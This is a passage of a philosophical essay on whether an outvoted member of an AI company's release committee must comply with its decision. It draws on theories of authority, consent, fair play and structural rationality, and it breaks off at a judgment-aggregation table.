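Always following the committee is slightly better than always following her own judgment, since her vote is part of its decision and the others sometimes correct her. But following it except when the vote is close is better still. So the thesis could support a general policy of deference and still give her no reason to defer in this case. The figures leave out the value of colleagues being able to rely on one another, which also counts among the reasons that apply to her. The exception may not be worth making if it improves accuracy only slightly and leaves nobody knowing whether she will carry out a close vote.

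On Raz's view, the committee can also have authority over some people but not others. An engineer who cannot interpret the safety results has more to gain from following the committee than she does. And since her reasons include not injuring strangers, the committee's skill at predicting what will sell gives it no authority over her.

Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but his right to perform it comes mainly from her consent. Raz can accept this example, because he thinks that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. The decision to release a model that might injure other people is not obviously such a matter.

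### Estlund's epistemic proceduralism

Estlund's own theory gives reliability a smaller role. He agrees with Rousseau that fairness isn't enough. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, he imagines citizens who discuss a question thoroughly and then choose at random among the options that anyone still supports. This procedure treats everyone equally, but it makes no use of what they learned from the discussion. But he rejects Rousseau's view that only correct decisions are legitimate, because a jury's verdict can bind a jailer even if the jury was wrong.

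He calls the resulting theory epistemic proceduralism, "epistemic" meaning that it has to do with knowledge. A decision can bind people, within limits, if the procedure meets two conditions:

1. It tends to get the right answer more often than a random choice would.
2. It is the most reliable procedure that people can justify to one another in terms acceptable to every "qualified" point of view.

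The outvoted member can therefore believe that the committee is right somewhat more often than chance, but wrong about this model, and still have a duty to comply.

A point of view can be qualified even if it is mistaken. As Estlund puts it, even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, it does not follow that others may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. But someone who thinks his race has a right to rule the others is not qualified, and his objections don't count. Estlund intends this condition to exclude rule by experts. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, which might well produce better laws. Estlund replies that even if someone corrected the educated group for race, gender and religion, it might have other biases that nobody has identified. He claims only that a person could reasonably worry about such biases, not that they exist.

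Estlund's second condition is also hard for a release committee to meet. People outside the company could reasonably worry that seven employees who may profit from a launch will underestimate its risks. If adding independent evaluators would answer this objection without making the committee less reliable, the condition seems to require them. Estlund also thinks protecting dissent helps a society find and correct its mistakes. A company that punishes members for voting against a launch makes the committee's votes less reliable and so weakens its claim to the members' cooperation.

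### Normative consent

None of this explains why a fairly reliable procedure should create a duty. Estlund's answer is an idea he calls normative consent. Its argument, somewhat simplified, is:

1. If a person consents to an authority, she is under it.
2. If it would be wrong to refuse consent, a refusal has no effect, and she is under the authority as if she had consented.
3. Someone whom nobody asked is in the same position, because refusing would not have freed her.
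4. It would be wrong to refuse consent to a procedure that meets the conditions of epistemic proceduralism.
5. So people under such a procedure have a duty to obey it, whether or not they have consented.

Estlund supports the second step with the example of two roommates, one of whom objects every time the other wants to play his stereo. Eventually it becomes wrong to keep objecting, and the roommate with the stereo may play it as if the other had agreed. The fourth step depends on how much good the procedure does. If a society had no criminal courts and some people devised a decent system of jury trials, Estlund thinks it would be wrong for anyone to refuse to accept its verdicts.

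William Edmundson objects that when a rich man wrongly refuses to give five dollars to a starving stranger, nobody thinks the money now belongs to the stranger as if it had been given to him. Estlund answers that his theory is about consent to authority and implies nothing about gifts. He also allows that a wrongful refusal can still count when the issue is coercion or something invasive. These limits are sensible, but they make the second step look less like a general principle. The stereo case doesn't involve authority either, so Estlund needs to explain why consent to authority should work like that case and not like the others.

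Henry Richardson doubts that people in a society that already works need to promise obedience, since they may cooperate out of mutual trust. Estlund replies that such a society still has a "compliance gap", meaning that people comply less than they would if they believed they had a duty to obey. He cites an official estimate that simple tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001, and conjectures that many people break the law because they think they are justified. The gap may be small inside a company, where wages and the risk of dismissal already keep people fairly compliant. If so, refusing to accept the committee's authority is less clearly wrong.

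Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, argues that Estlund's examples show only that people have a duty to help with urgent tasks. This duty sometimes requires following a leader, but it doesn't require consenting to the leader's authority, and it gives people no reason to follow orders that don't serve the task. If the committee's urgent task is to prevent dangerous releases, its members have a clear reason to obey a vote for delay but a less clear reason to obey a vote for release.

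Estlund could reply that the company needs a body whose decisions people carry out even when they disagree, because otherwise every member whose signature is required has a veto. This is a good reply if the likely harm from a mistaken release is moderate. If the likely harm is severe, a company might reasonably want several people to have vetoes, and Estlund accepts that some decisions are too unjust to bind anyone.

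Critics also doubt that democracies meet the first condition. Gerald Gaus complains that Estlund gives no systematic argument that discussion makes voters better judges, and Estlund concedes this. He calls several of his premises "provisional leaps". He defends them against objections and explores what theory they would support, but does not claim to have proved them. Hall argues that real democracies will do no better than a coin toss, because people with different basic values will not recognise one another's good reasons. A release committee is less vulnerable to Hall's objection, because its members may agree about what counts as a safe model and disagree mainly about whether this one qualifies.

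### If someone knows the answer

Peter (2016), in *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, imagines a town that wants to build a bridge. The only question is whether the design is stable, and the town's engineer can tell that it is, so a vote would be pointless. Peter concludes that anyone who defends voting because of its results faces a dilemma. If someone has the expertise to identify the correct decision, either that person should decide or the case for voting must rest on something other than reliability.

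She thinks Estlund's theory has this problem too, since someone would have to know which decisions are correct to say which procedure is most reliable. But people can often tell that a method is reliable without knowing the answer to the question in front of them. For example, a company might test its committee on models whose flaws it already knows, then rely on the committee to judge a new one.

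The majority's position is harder to defend in the bridge case. Suppose the disputed safety question is narrow and technical, only the outvoted member has the training to answer it, and her colleagues know this. If they outvote her anyway, the reliability of committees gives her no reason to defer, and the company should probably have let her decide. If her colleagues reasonably doubt her expertise, Estlund's question about what makes her the boss has more force, because she may have no way to show that she is right even if she knows it.

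Peter thinks voting belongs where no one has that kind of expertise. People who consider one another equally likely to be mistaken may still disagree after they have shared their evidence and found no error. She argues that each then has a reason to move towards the other's view, whether or not doing so makes them more accurate. In her view, they are accountable to one another as well as to the truth. However, committee members who have worked through the implications of the evidence may give less weight to the views of members relying on a gut reaction. If nobody on the release committee has such an advantage, the outvoted member and the four who won should probably all become less confident.

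### How reliable is reliable enough?

Monaghan accepts Estlund's general approach, which he calls instrumental proceduralism, but he thinks Estlund sets the standard too low. He imagines a court that decides guilt by tossing a coin weighted to be right 50.01% of the time. The coin is better than random, but nobody would think its verdicts legitimate. Estlund can answer that a jury trial is more reliable and just as acceptable, so the coin fails his second condition. But if the coin were the best acceptable procedure, Estlund could not give that answer, and Monaghan would still deny that its verdicts were legitimate.

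He therefore requires a procedure to be highly reliable, in addition to his rule against predictable failures. The Mercator map, for example, is a good guide to whether Germany is larger than Belgium but makes Greenland look about as large as Africa. Likewise, a committee's good record of judging whether models give offensive answers is little reason to defer to it on whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

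Monaghan also suggests that legitimacy may come in degrees, so that a barely reliable procedure confers very little. If so, a committee that is right 87% of the time has a much stronger claim to its members' deference than one that is right 52% of the time, even if their votes are equally fair.

His last requirement is that the failures should not fall mostly on one group. If a court were right in 90% of cases but nearly all its mistakes harmed the same minority, members of that minority could fairly ask why they should obey it. Suppose a release committee judges 100 models and gets 13 wrong. If all 13 were safe models that it held back, most of the loss falls on the company and its customers. If all 13 were dangerous models that it released, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision. The committee is right 87% of the time in both cases, but in the second every mistake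 was a release, so a member asked to sign for another release has much less reason to trust the majority than an 87% success rate would normally give.

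## Does joining an organisation commit a member to its decisions?

A member who has little reason to trust the majority's judgment may still have agreed to abide by its decisions. The dissenter on the release committee applied for her job, signed a contract and accepted a seat on the committee. A colleague might tell her that she is therefore bound by the committee's decisions, much as someone who promises to help a friend move has to turn up even if she thinks the friend chose a bad flat.

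### Consent

John Locke thought only consent could put one adult under another's authority, because people are naturally free and equal. Few citizens have explicitly agreed to obey their government, so Locke argued that people consent tacitly by living in a country or even travelling on its roads.

A. John Simmons, a contemporary philosopher who shares Locke's starting point, doubts that this counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a board meeting. The chairman proposes a date and asks for objections, and the members consent by saying nothing. Their silence is consent because everyone understands it that way, they know how and when to object, objecting is easy, and dissent does not cost too much. Staying in the country of one's birth rarely meets these conditions. David Hume compared it to staying on a ship after being carried aboard against one's will, when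 the only way off is to jump into a stormy sea. (Estlund's normative consent avoids this problem by not requiring anyone to have agreed.)

Employees are much better placed to consent, since they apply, sign and can usually leave. In *Authority and Agreement*, Owens (2026) argues that an employment contract can give an employer real authority, but only if it contains the right kind of promise. A builder who agrees to renovate a kitchen has to do the renovation, but she has not agreed to take the customer's orders about anything the contract leaves open. An employee has agreed to take orders, a promise Owens calls an "acceptance of agency". She acts on the employer's behalf, and the employer takes responsibility for what it tells her to do. Suppose a company orders a manager to dismiss someone who may not deserve it. The manager is responsible for how tactfully she breaks the news, but the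 company is responsible for the dismissal. She is not necessarily acting wrongly by carrying it out, even if she knows the dismissal is a mistake.

An employee's promise to follow orders covers mistaken ones because a firm could not function if each employee followed her own view of what was best for it. Owens thinks the promise has value even if she can resign whenever she likes, because an employer could fairly feel misled by someone who resigned at the first order she disliked.

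Some orders do not bind at all. A driver ordered to take the company van to twice the speed limit has no duty to obey, and is responsible himself if he does. Owens adds that employees must work out which decisions are the employer's to make, and are responsible if they get this wrong. So the committee member can't assume that the company will bear all the responsibility for her signature. She first has to decide whether this is the sort of decision she promised to carry out.

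### How free was the agreement?

Owens says that a person's choice to enter a situation can bind her to its rules only if she could have found out about them, could have stayed away without excessive sacrifice, and was not deceived or coerced. An employee at an AI company might have doubts on each point.

Leaving can be hard. González-Ricoy's *Little Republics* mentions agreements not to join a competitor, a shortage of other jobs, the benefits of seniority, and ties to colleagues. Employees of technology companies often also have unvested equity, shares they receive only if they stay until certain dates. Suppose the committee member joined with a grant of shares worth $800,000 that vests evenly over four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she loses $500,000, or $1.5 million if the company's value has tripled by then.

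These costs do not cancel her original promise. She knew about the vesting dates when she signed, and losing a fortune is not like drowning. Even a promise made to avoid something terrible can bind, as when soldiers agree to surrender in return for their lives. But the shares make it harder to treat her staying as fresh consent to each new decision, because she may only be waiting for the next vesting date.

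Withheld information is more damaging. Suppose the recruiter told her that outside testers had to approve every release, although executives had already dropped that rule. She might not have joined if she had known, and it would be odd for the company to hold her to a promise it obtained by misleading her. She still has to file honest expense claims, though, and she may still owe something to colleagues on the committee who knew nothing about the deception. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, makes trustworthiness one of four conditions of authority, and points out that anyone who defers to others becomes vulnerable to their choices. An employer that lied about how it makes safety decisions is not in a good position to ask her to defer to those decisions.

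A change of mission is harder to judge. Most employment contracts let managers change an employee's duties without asking her, so she can hardly complain when they do. But someone who joined a small laboratory to study how to make models safe did not obviously promise to help sell them to as many people as possible. The company could reply that she stayed after it announced the new plan. By Simmons's conditions, staying would be strong evidence of consent if managers explained the change, invited objections and let people who disagreed leave with their shares, but weak evidence if she learned about the change from a press release and would have lost her shares by leaving.

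### Fair play

In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), H. L. A. Hart proposed a source of obligation that doesn't require a promise. He argued that people who restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls called this the duty of fair play and set out its conditions in a 1964 paper. The scheme must be just, its benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, cooperating must require some sacrifice, and the person must have accepted the benefits. Rawls used this duty to explain how a citizen could have a duty to obey a law she thought unjust.

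Robert Nozick objected that the principle of fair play would let people impose duties on their neighbours by giving them things. He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. Someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts from his window does not seem to owe the others a day of his time. Defenders of fair play answer that some benefits, such as basic security, are so important that people owe their share whether or not they accepted them.

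Nozick's objection may not apply to the committee member, because she has probably accepted the benefits of other members' compliance. Suppose the committee voted 4 to 3 last spring to delay another model. She was in the majority, and the three who lost cancelled their launch plans and gave up their bonuses. She benefited from their compliance, so they can reasonably expect her to comply when she loses a vote.

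This argument works best​ for ordinary disagreements, however.

Her colleagues gave up bonuses and a product they thought useful, but that does not show that she should help release a product she thinks will injure people. The duty is also directed at free riders, who take the benefits of a scheme and leave the burdens to others. Someone who withholds her taxes and gives the money to Oxfam is not a free rider in the usual sense, and neither is someone who refuses to sign for the sake of strangers and loses her own bonus as a result.

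### Joint commitment and roles

Margaret Gilbert thinks that people can owe one another cooperation without a promise or a benefit. Her favourite example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other has standing to complain. On Gilbert's account, each has openly shown that she is ready to commit herself with the other to walking together, and both know this. The resulting commitment belongs to both, so neither can cancel it alone. In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), she extends the idea to whole societies. The seven committee members could be jointly committed to accepting the results of their votes, in which case the dissenter would owe it to the other six to go along with this decision.

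Gilbert's conditions are easy to meet. People can enter a joint commitment under pressure, and it can have an immoral aim, because she does not think the obligations it creates are moral requirements. A bank robber could owe his partners his help in her sense, even though he ought not to give it. Her theory therefore explains well why the dissenter's colleagues would feel let down if she refused to sign, but it does not settle whether she should refuse.

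Roles also come with duties. A director has to read the board papers, declare conflicts of interest and act for the good of the company. Simmons called these positional duties and argued that they are morally binding only if something besides the position makes them so, such as the person's decision to take the job. A person therefore has a role duty only if they accepted the role, the institution is at least tolerable, and the role really includes the act. Such a duty can also be a reason not to go along with the others. The company gave the committee member her seat so that she would examine the safety evidence, and she would fail in that role if she kept quiet to please the majority.

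### Managers and private government

Christopher McMahon doubts that promises can justify the authority of managers in large companies. *Authority and Autonomy* (1998), a review article on his work, distinguishes three kinds of authority, based on promises, on expertise, and on making cooperation possible. It illustrates the third with a restaurant owner in the segregated American South who might have liked to serve black customers but feared that whites would boycott him if his competitors still refused to. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bound all the owners at once, so he could serve black customers without that risk.

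A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of McMahon's later book, *Public Capitalism*, explains how he applies this to companies. An executive's authority is legitimate if nearly everyone in the organisation, reasoning correctly, would find sufficient reason, apart from the threat of punishment, to do as she says. Employees often disagree about what is good for the public. In the reviewer's example, some people at Lego might think a princess set reinforces traditional gender roles. They can still make toys together if each is willing to make concessions when the others would do the same. McMahon thinks people have sufficient reason to make such concessions only under a liberal democratic procedure. Most companies have no such procedure of their own, so he treats them as subordinate agencies of a democratic government.

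This would give an engineer who had no vote on the release committee a reason to carry out its decision. But the reviewer objects that a government agency may not pursue any public good it likes. If the legislature has not decided to build nuclear weapons, the National Institutes of Health may not build them in its laboratories. Similarly, if a legislature has not considered the risks of a new kind of model, its silence is a poor reason to think it has authorised a company to impose them. In *McMahon on Workplace Democracy*, Moriarty (2006) also questions the analogy and suggests that firms are more like states in some ways, and less like them in others, than McMahon allows.

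Elizabeth Anderson uses the same analogy to criticise employers. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that a firm governs its workers, since it gives them orders and punishes disobedience, and that this government is private because workers have no say in it. As González-Ricoy summarises her view, companies under laissez-faire capitalism are small dictatorships that restrict civil liberties, monitor behaviour closely and can exile people immediately. Anderson does not think the freedom to resign adequately answers this criticism, because Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

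The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that firms have any special authority. They wrote that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you a particular brand of tuna, because either side can end the relationship. González-Ricoy replies that an employer can remove an employee from the firm, but an employee can only leave. In *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation*, Beckman (2026) makes a more limited objection to Anderson's side. He argues that managers exercise authority only if they intend people to comply with their directives and people generally do, which is true of some companies but not necessarily all. A company that routinely requires its staff to carry out launch decisions would probably meet both conditions.

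Anderson's criticism makes an employee's promise a poor justification for her employer's power over her, but it does not imply that she may ignore her contract. She can still owe her employer what she promised, even if the employer has too much power over her. The outvoted member is better off than most employees because she has a vote, although this protects her less if the chief executive can dissolve the committee whenever its decision is unwelcome.

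### "Disagree and commit"

Many technology companies tell staff to "disagree and commit", a rule associated with Intel and Amazon. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, later Intel's chief executive, recommended that people discuss a question freely, reach a clear decision and then support it fully, even if they disagree. Amazon's version requires leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when this is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once the decision is final.

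The first half of the rule matters for the second, because a company that punishes people for objecting has broken its part of the agreement. If the company does its part, anyone who knew about the rule and accepted the job has a reason to follow it based on a promise, and colleagues who have carried out one another's decisions have a reason based on fair play. McMahon adds that without the rule, people who disagree could get little done together.

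Jeff Bezos wrote in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2016 that he had doubts about a programme Amazon's studio wanted to make, but told the team that he disagreed and would commit. He had the power to stop the programme, so his example shows that a superior can follow the rule by giving way to his staff, but not that they have to give way to him. Also, the main risk was that Amazon would waste money on a dull programme. Bezos said in the same letter that many decisions are reversible and so need only a light process. A company may not be able to reverse a model's release, however, particularly if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

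All of this supports doing one's part, but it is much weaker support for enthusiasm.

### Supporting a decision in public

Boards often expect more of their members. ICDA's *Board solidarity*, a help sheet for directors of community organisations, says that a properly made decision belongs to every board member. Those who voted against it should not criticise it to outsiders or campaign against it elsewhere, and should defend it as best they can. They may try to persuade the board to change it, but if they fail and think the decision is utterly wrong, they may have to consider resigning.

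One argument for requiring directors to appear to agree is that an incorporated association is a single legal person and can have only one opinion at a time. This is a reason for the association to have one official position, but its directors can still disagree publicly. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates, and judges on the United States Supreme Court publish dissents. Both bodies still reach decisions that people can act on.

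Confidentiality is better justified, because directors speak more frankly if they trust one another not to repeat the discussion outside, and a director who has relied on her colleagues' discretion owes them hers. Fair play and her acceptance of the role therefore both support a duty not to campaign against ordinary decisions. A duty to defend those decisions has to come from the role, as it does for a company spokesperson. A dissenter can usually follow ICDA's suggestion and explain why the board made the decision. Gilbert thinks that a group can be jointly committed to a view that some of its members do not hold, and that a member may say that she disagrees if she makes clear that she is speaking personally.

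Solidarity is harder to defend when outsiders rely on it to judge their own safety. If a company reassures the public that its whole board is confident in a model, a director who knows that three members voted against the release may be helping to mislead people by staying silent. (Some AI companies have asked departing employees not to criticise them, which extends a similar demand to people who no longer take part in decisions.)

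### People who promised nothing

The committee member can promise her own time and effort, but she cannot waive other people's rights. If someone gives a friend permission to park in a neighbour's drive, the neighbour can still object. Likewise, neither employees' promises nor the committee's vote binds the people whom a dangerous model might injure.

McMahon thinks promises to do immoral things are invalid. Owens disagrees, because employers need authority partly to settle moral disagreements, and a promise that lapsed whenever an order was wrong would not help settle them. Owens is probably right about orders like the one to dismiss an employee unfairly. But that employee had also agreed to work for the company, knowing it could dismiss him. Strangers have made no such agreement, so the example does not show that a promise can oblige someone to carry out a decision to endanger them.

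A risk to strangers does not always release an employee from her promise. A delivery company puts pedestrians at some risk whenever it sends out a van, and its drivers still have to turn up for work. The risk is acceptable because it is small, the company takes care to control it and nearly everyone benefits from deliveries, not because the driver signed a contract. Similarly, the committee member's promise can oblige her to help with a release whose risks are permissible, even if she would have preferred to wait, but it cannot make an impermissible risk permissible.

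The committee may have disagreed about that. She has some reason to accept its finding when the evidence is closely balanced, because she agreed to decide such questions with her colleagues and may be mistaken herself. That reason no longer applies if she has strong evidence that the release would seriously injure people. As Adams notes, a boss's order displaces an employee's other work-related reasons, and the danger to strangers is not a work-related reason. If she goes back on her word, she may owe her colleagues an explanation and as much notice as she can give.

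## Is it rational to follow a decision as part of a practice one supports?

Suppose the committee member had promised her colleagues nothing. She might still think that a committee vote is the right way to decide on releases, and she wants the others to carry out the votes she wins. If she signs, she does her part in a practice she supports. Julian Nida-Rümelin's theory of structural rationality tries to explain why it is rational to sign for the practice's sake, even though she thinks this release is a mistake and the practice would survive one refusal.

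### Cooperation when defecting pays

The theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so according to textbook game theory, both players should defect, at least if they play only once. They then get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

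Nida-Rümelin (2019), in *Cooperation*, defines a cooperative act as choosing the option that pays less whatever the other player does, in a situation of this type. On the textbook theory, every such act is irrational. In a talk, *Cooperation and (structural) Rationality* (2013), he traces the problem to the assumption that a rational act must have the best consequences. On his account, a player can also think about the pattern that her act and the other player's act make up together. She would rather belong to the pattern in which both cooperate than to the one in which both defect, and cooperating is her part in it. (If she is sure that the other player will defect, there is no such pattern to join, and cooperating just costs her 1.)

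Consequences still matter on this view. In an essay for Hollis and Vossenkuhl's *Moralische Entscheidung und rationale Wahl* (1992) ("Moral Decision and Rational Choice"), Nida-Rümelin makes them central to practical rationality, as long as people consider the consequences of a structure of actions and not of each act in isolation. Someone learning the piano could skip any one evening's practice without playing noticeably worse, but she practises tonight because she wants to be a person who practises most evenings.

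A game theorist may object that someone who prefers to cooperate isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs should already include everything she cares about. Nida-Rümelin's essay suggests an answer. According to a theorem of utility theory, a person whose preferences are complete and consistent, including her preferences between gambles, acts as if she were maximising some quantity. This holds whatever her reasons for those preferences, so it could be true even of someone who always acted on moral principle. The theorist can therefore assign a higher number to cooperating once he has seen her cooperate, but the number only records her choice. The payoffs in the table instead measure how much each player wants the results, apart from any wish to do her part.

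### Compliance as cooperation

The table poses a problem for selfish players, but not for an impartial consequentialist, who wants the best total result. Mutual cooperation produces 6 units in total, one-sided defection 4 and mutual defection 2, so she would cooperate whatever the other player did. She has a problem only when the players disagree about what is best, as the committee's members do.

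Two members who usually vote on opposite sides might each win one vote and lose one. Based on her own view of what is good for everyone, each assigns a value of 3 to the other's help in carrying out the decision she won, and a value of 1 to blocking the decision she lost. If both comply, each values the result at 3. If one blocks and the other complies, the blocker values it at 4 and the other at 0. If both block, each values it at 1. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, although neither member is selfish. Complying with a vote one has lost is then a form of cooperation in Nida-Rümelin's sense.

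In this example, the argument would fail if blocking a bad release were worth 5 units to each member. Mutual blocking would then be worth 5, while mutual compliance would still be worth 3. Both members would do better under a rule that let either of them stop a release, so neither would have reason to support a practice of carrying out every vote.

This kind of cooperation does not require people to agree on outcomes. Nida-Rümelin (1991), in *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie* ("On the Philosophy of Democracy"), describes a group of hikers who agree that one of them, Karl, will decide for everyone if they get into danger. The weather turns, and Karl decides that they should rope down a steep face. Another hiker, Peter, is convinced that a slow descent by the north side would be much safer. The others would never leave him behind, so he could get his way by refusing to move. Peter might be right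 to do this if the group had not agreed to let Karl decide, but because it did, he needs a special justification. He may have one, and may even have a duty to refuse, if he is convinced that Karl's route means certain death.

An outvoted member whose signature is needed is in Peter's position. She and her colleagues agree on a secondary rule, a term Nida-Rümelin takes from H. L. A. Hart for a rule about how people make or change other rules and decisions. She can still prefer delay to release, but her willingness to sign expresses a higher-order preference about how the company should settle such questions. This preference is much like the preferences over combinations of votes and actions that Hansson uses to resolve Wollheim's paradox.

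In a footnote, Nida-Rümelin places this view between the positivist and consequentialist extremes. He holds that a mistaken decision that respects the structure of decision-making can create a duty, but only if the structure itself deserves support, which the positivist extreme does not require. Unlike the consequentialist extreme, he also gives secondary rules moral weight of their own, so Peter has more to consider than which route is better.

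### Plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a different account of why people should stick to their decisions. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people with limited time and attention make plans so that they don't have to deliberate again at every step. Someone who plans to catch the morning train rules out conflicting options and doesn't reopen the question at breakfast unless something unexpected happens.

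Bratman thinks this stability has limits. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Bratman thinks a rational person who already has the money wouldn't drink. Suppose the committee member's colleagues carried out the votes she won because they expected her to carry out the votes she lost, and she is leaving the company tomorrow. Like the person who has the money, she already has her benefit. Planning alone seems to give her no reason to sign, whereas on Nida-Rümelin's account signing is still her part in the pattern she endorses.

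Bratman's theory of shared activity doesn't fit the outvoted member well either. In his example, two people paint a house together when, roughly, each intends that they paint it, each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and both know this. The outvoted member doesn't intend that the company release the model, and at most shares a plan to settle releases by vote.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro builds on Bratman's work, but his account also covers people in her position. In *Legality* (2011), he argues that legal systems are organisations for making plans, and that they can work even if many participants don't care about the aim. A plan lets people who disagree act together because they can find out what it requires without repeating the disagreement. The more a plan's designers trusted the people who carry it out, the more judgment it should leave to them. So if the company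 designed the signature as a check by someone it trusts to judge safety, the plan itself may allow her to refuse to sign.

A committee member who accepts a plan that gives the committee the final say is incoherent if she ignores the vote without reconsidering the plan. But members of a criminal gang who accept their boss's plan are incoherent in the same way if they ignore it without reconsidering it. Nida-Rümelin's theory also requires that people have good reason to support the practice.

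### Is it a fetish?

Consequentialists can reply that this attaches too much importance to patterns. If the committee would go on working after one refusal, refusing does the practice no harm and prevents a bad release. A member who signs anyway seems to care more about the pattern than about the people it is supposed to benefit. Smart accused rule-consequentialists of rule-worship, and the charge would apply to her as well.

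Nida-Rümelin, who began as a consequentialist, recalls in *Structural rationality in game theory* (1998) thinking that a critical mind cannot accept a duty merely because someone derives it from a general principle. One can fairly ask whether the same objection applies to a duty derived from a pattern.

His best answer is that the member values the pattern for what it achieves, which nobody can achieve by choosing each act separately. Every member could truthfully say that one refusal would do no harm. If that were reason enough for her to refuse, it would be reason enough for the others, and no vote would be worth winning. The consequentialist will reply that the others won't refuse, and that her refusal doesn't cause theirs. That is true, but she would still be relying on their compliance while withholding her own. Her colleagues can object that this is unfair, but being unfair doesn't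 make it irrational. The theory therefore works better as a defence of people who comply than as a criticism of those who don't.

The structural view also needs a way to choose between patterns. Signing fits the pattern "carry out every vote", but refusing might fit "carry out every vote unless there is strong evidence of grave danger". Two members could each act structurally, one by signing and one by refusing. They would have to decide which practice deserves support, and that will depend in large part on consequences.

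### Which practices deserve support

In *Die gefährdete Rationalität der Demokratie* ("The Endangered Rationality of Democracy"), Nida-Rümelin's test is whether everyone could rationally accept the rules. People need not reach a consensus through discussion, and the rules need not be better than all others. Institutions that arose by historical accident can pass if they treat people as free, equal and capable of reasoning. The test matters because cooperation can harm outsiders, as when two companies in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate by fixing prices. Similarly, a practice of carrying out every release vote might suit all seven committee members even though the people at risk could reasonably reject it.

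Individual rights are part of what makes a procedure acceptable. Nida-Rümelin thinks that people who see themselves as directing their own lives would never agree to collective decisions without such rights. He discusses Amartya Sen's example of a prude and a libertine with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Both therefore prefer the prude's reading it to the libertine's reading it. But if each may decide what he himself reads, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" beats "nobody reads it". The three rankings form a circle. Sen's general result is that a rule for combining preferences cannot always respect both unanimous preferences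 and even minimal individual rights.

Nida-Rümelin concludes that rights should limit what a group may decide, and that the group should look for the best option only within those limits. This suggests that a majority of the committee can decide whether to release the model, but not what a member says she believes about it.

Members of such a practice also remain free to criticise its decisions. Nida-Rümelin says that criticising a properly made law is obviously legitimate, but that acting against it is legitimate only in narrow cases where there is a well-founded right of resistance. Civil disobedience is compatible with this because those who engage in it accept the democratic structure and appeal to it.

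Nida-Rümelin does not say whether companies should be democratic. He once thought that a democratic society was incomplete without some form of economic democracy, but now describes himself as agnostic and leaves the question to democratic legislatures. His account of cooperation can still apply to a company, since the hikers gave all the power to Karl. He also denies that people who act on a social role are irrational just because they aren't maximising anything. An engineer who had no vote could therefore rationally load the model onto the servers as part of his job. But Nida-Rümelin's theory of democracy does not tell us whether the engineer and the committee have good reason to support the way their company makes decisions.

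### Arrow's theorem and the collective will

Nida-Rümelin thinks there is no "will of the committee", though people often say that members should respect it. His main evidence is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without circles and also meet four conditions that he regards as the least a democratic method should satisfy. These include accepting any set of preferences and ranking any two options without regard to a third. The theorem is a result of logic, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

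Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle, as it did when the committee had a third option, limited release to a group of testers. Two members ranked full release first and limited release last, two ranked limited release first and delay last, and the three dissenters ranked delay first and full release last.

The committee could instead give each option two points for each first place and one for each second. Delay gets 8 points, limited release 7 and full release 6. But if someone withdraws limited release, full release beats delay by 4 to 3. The group's ranking of full release and delay has reversed even though no member changed her mind about them, which breaks the condition about third options.

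A more promising approach is to restrict the preferences that the method has to accept. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no circles if members' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie on a scale and each member likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Here the scale might run from full release through limited release to delay. The two members who like full release most and limited release least don't fit this scale. If they moved limited release to second place, it would beat full release by 5 to 2 and delay by 4 to 3. Nida-Rümelin replies that real preferences usually aren't single-peaked, and that citizens should not have to make them so. A small committee may still arrive at single-peaked preferences through discussion, if its members come to agree that the question is how cautious to be.

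He argues against what he calls the identity theory, which holds that democracy creates a collective actor whose decisions sum up its citizens' interests. Requiring a ranking without cycles means expecting the group to be rational in the way a person is. Since no acceptable method can guarantee this, he thinks democracy must rest on shared rules for making decisions rather than a shared will. On that view, the outvoted member owes her cooperation to her six colleagues, not to the committee as a separate party.

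The theorem doesn't quite prove this. It doesn't apply to a choice between only release and delay, where majority voting satisfies all four conditions. It also doesn't rule out that a group could form a coherent view in some way other than combining rankings. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can be agents if they organise their judgments as a connected set, which may mean overruling the majority on some of them.

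### When the order of questions decides

Even a choice between two options can raise the problem if the group also wants to give reasons. Suppose a company will release a model only if its capability is below a threshold and its safeguards are adequate. Three members, Dana, Eli and Fay, judge as follows.

| | Capability is below the threshold | Safeguards are adequate | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
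| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

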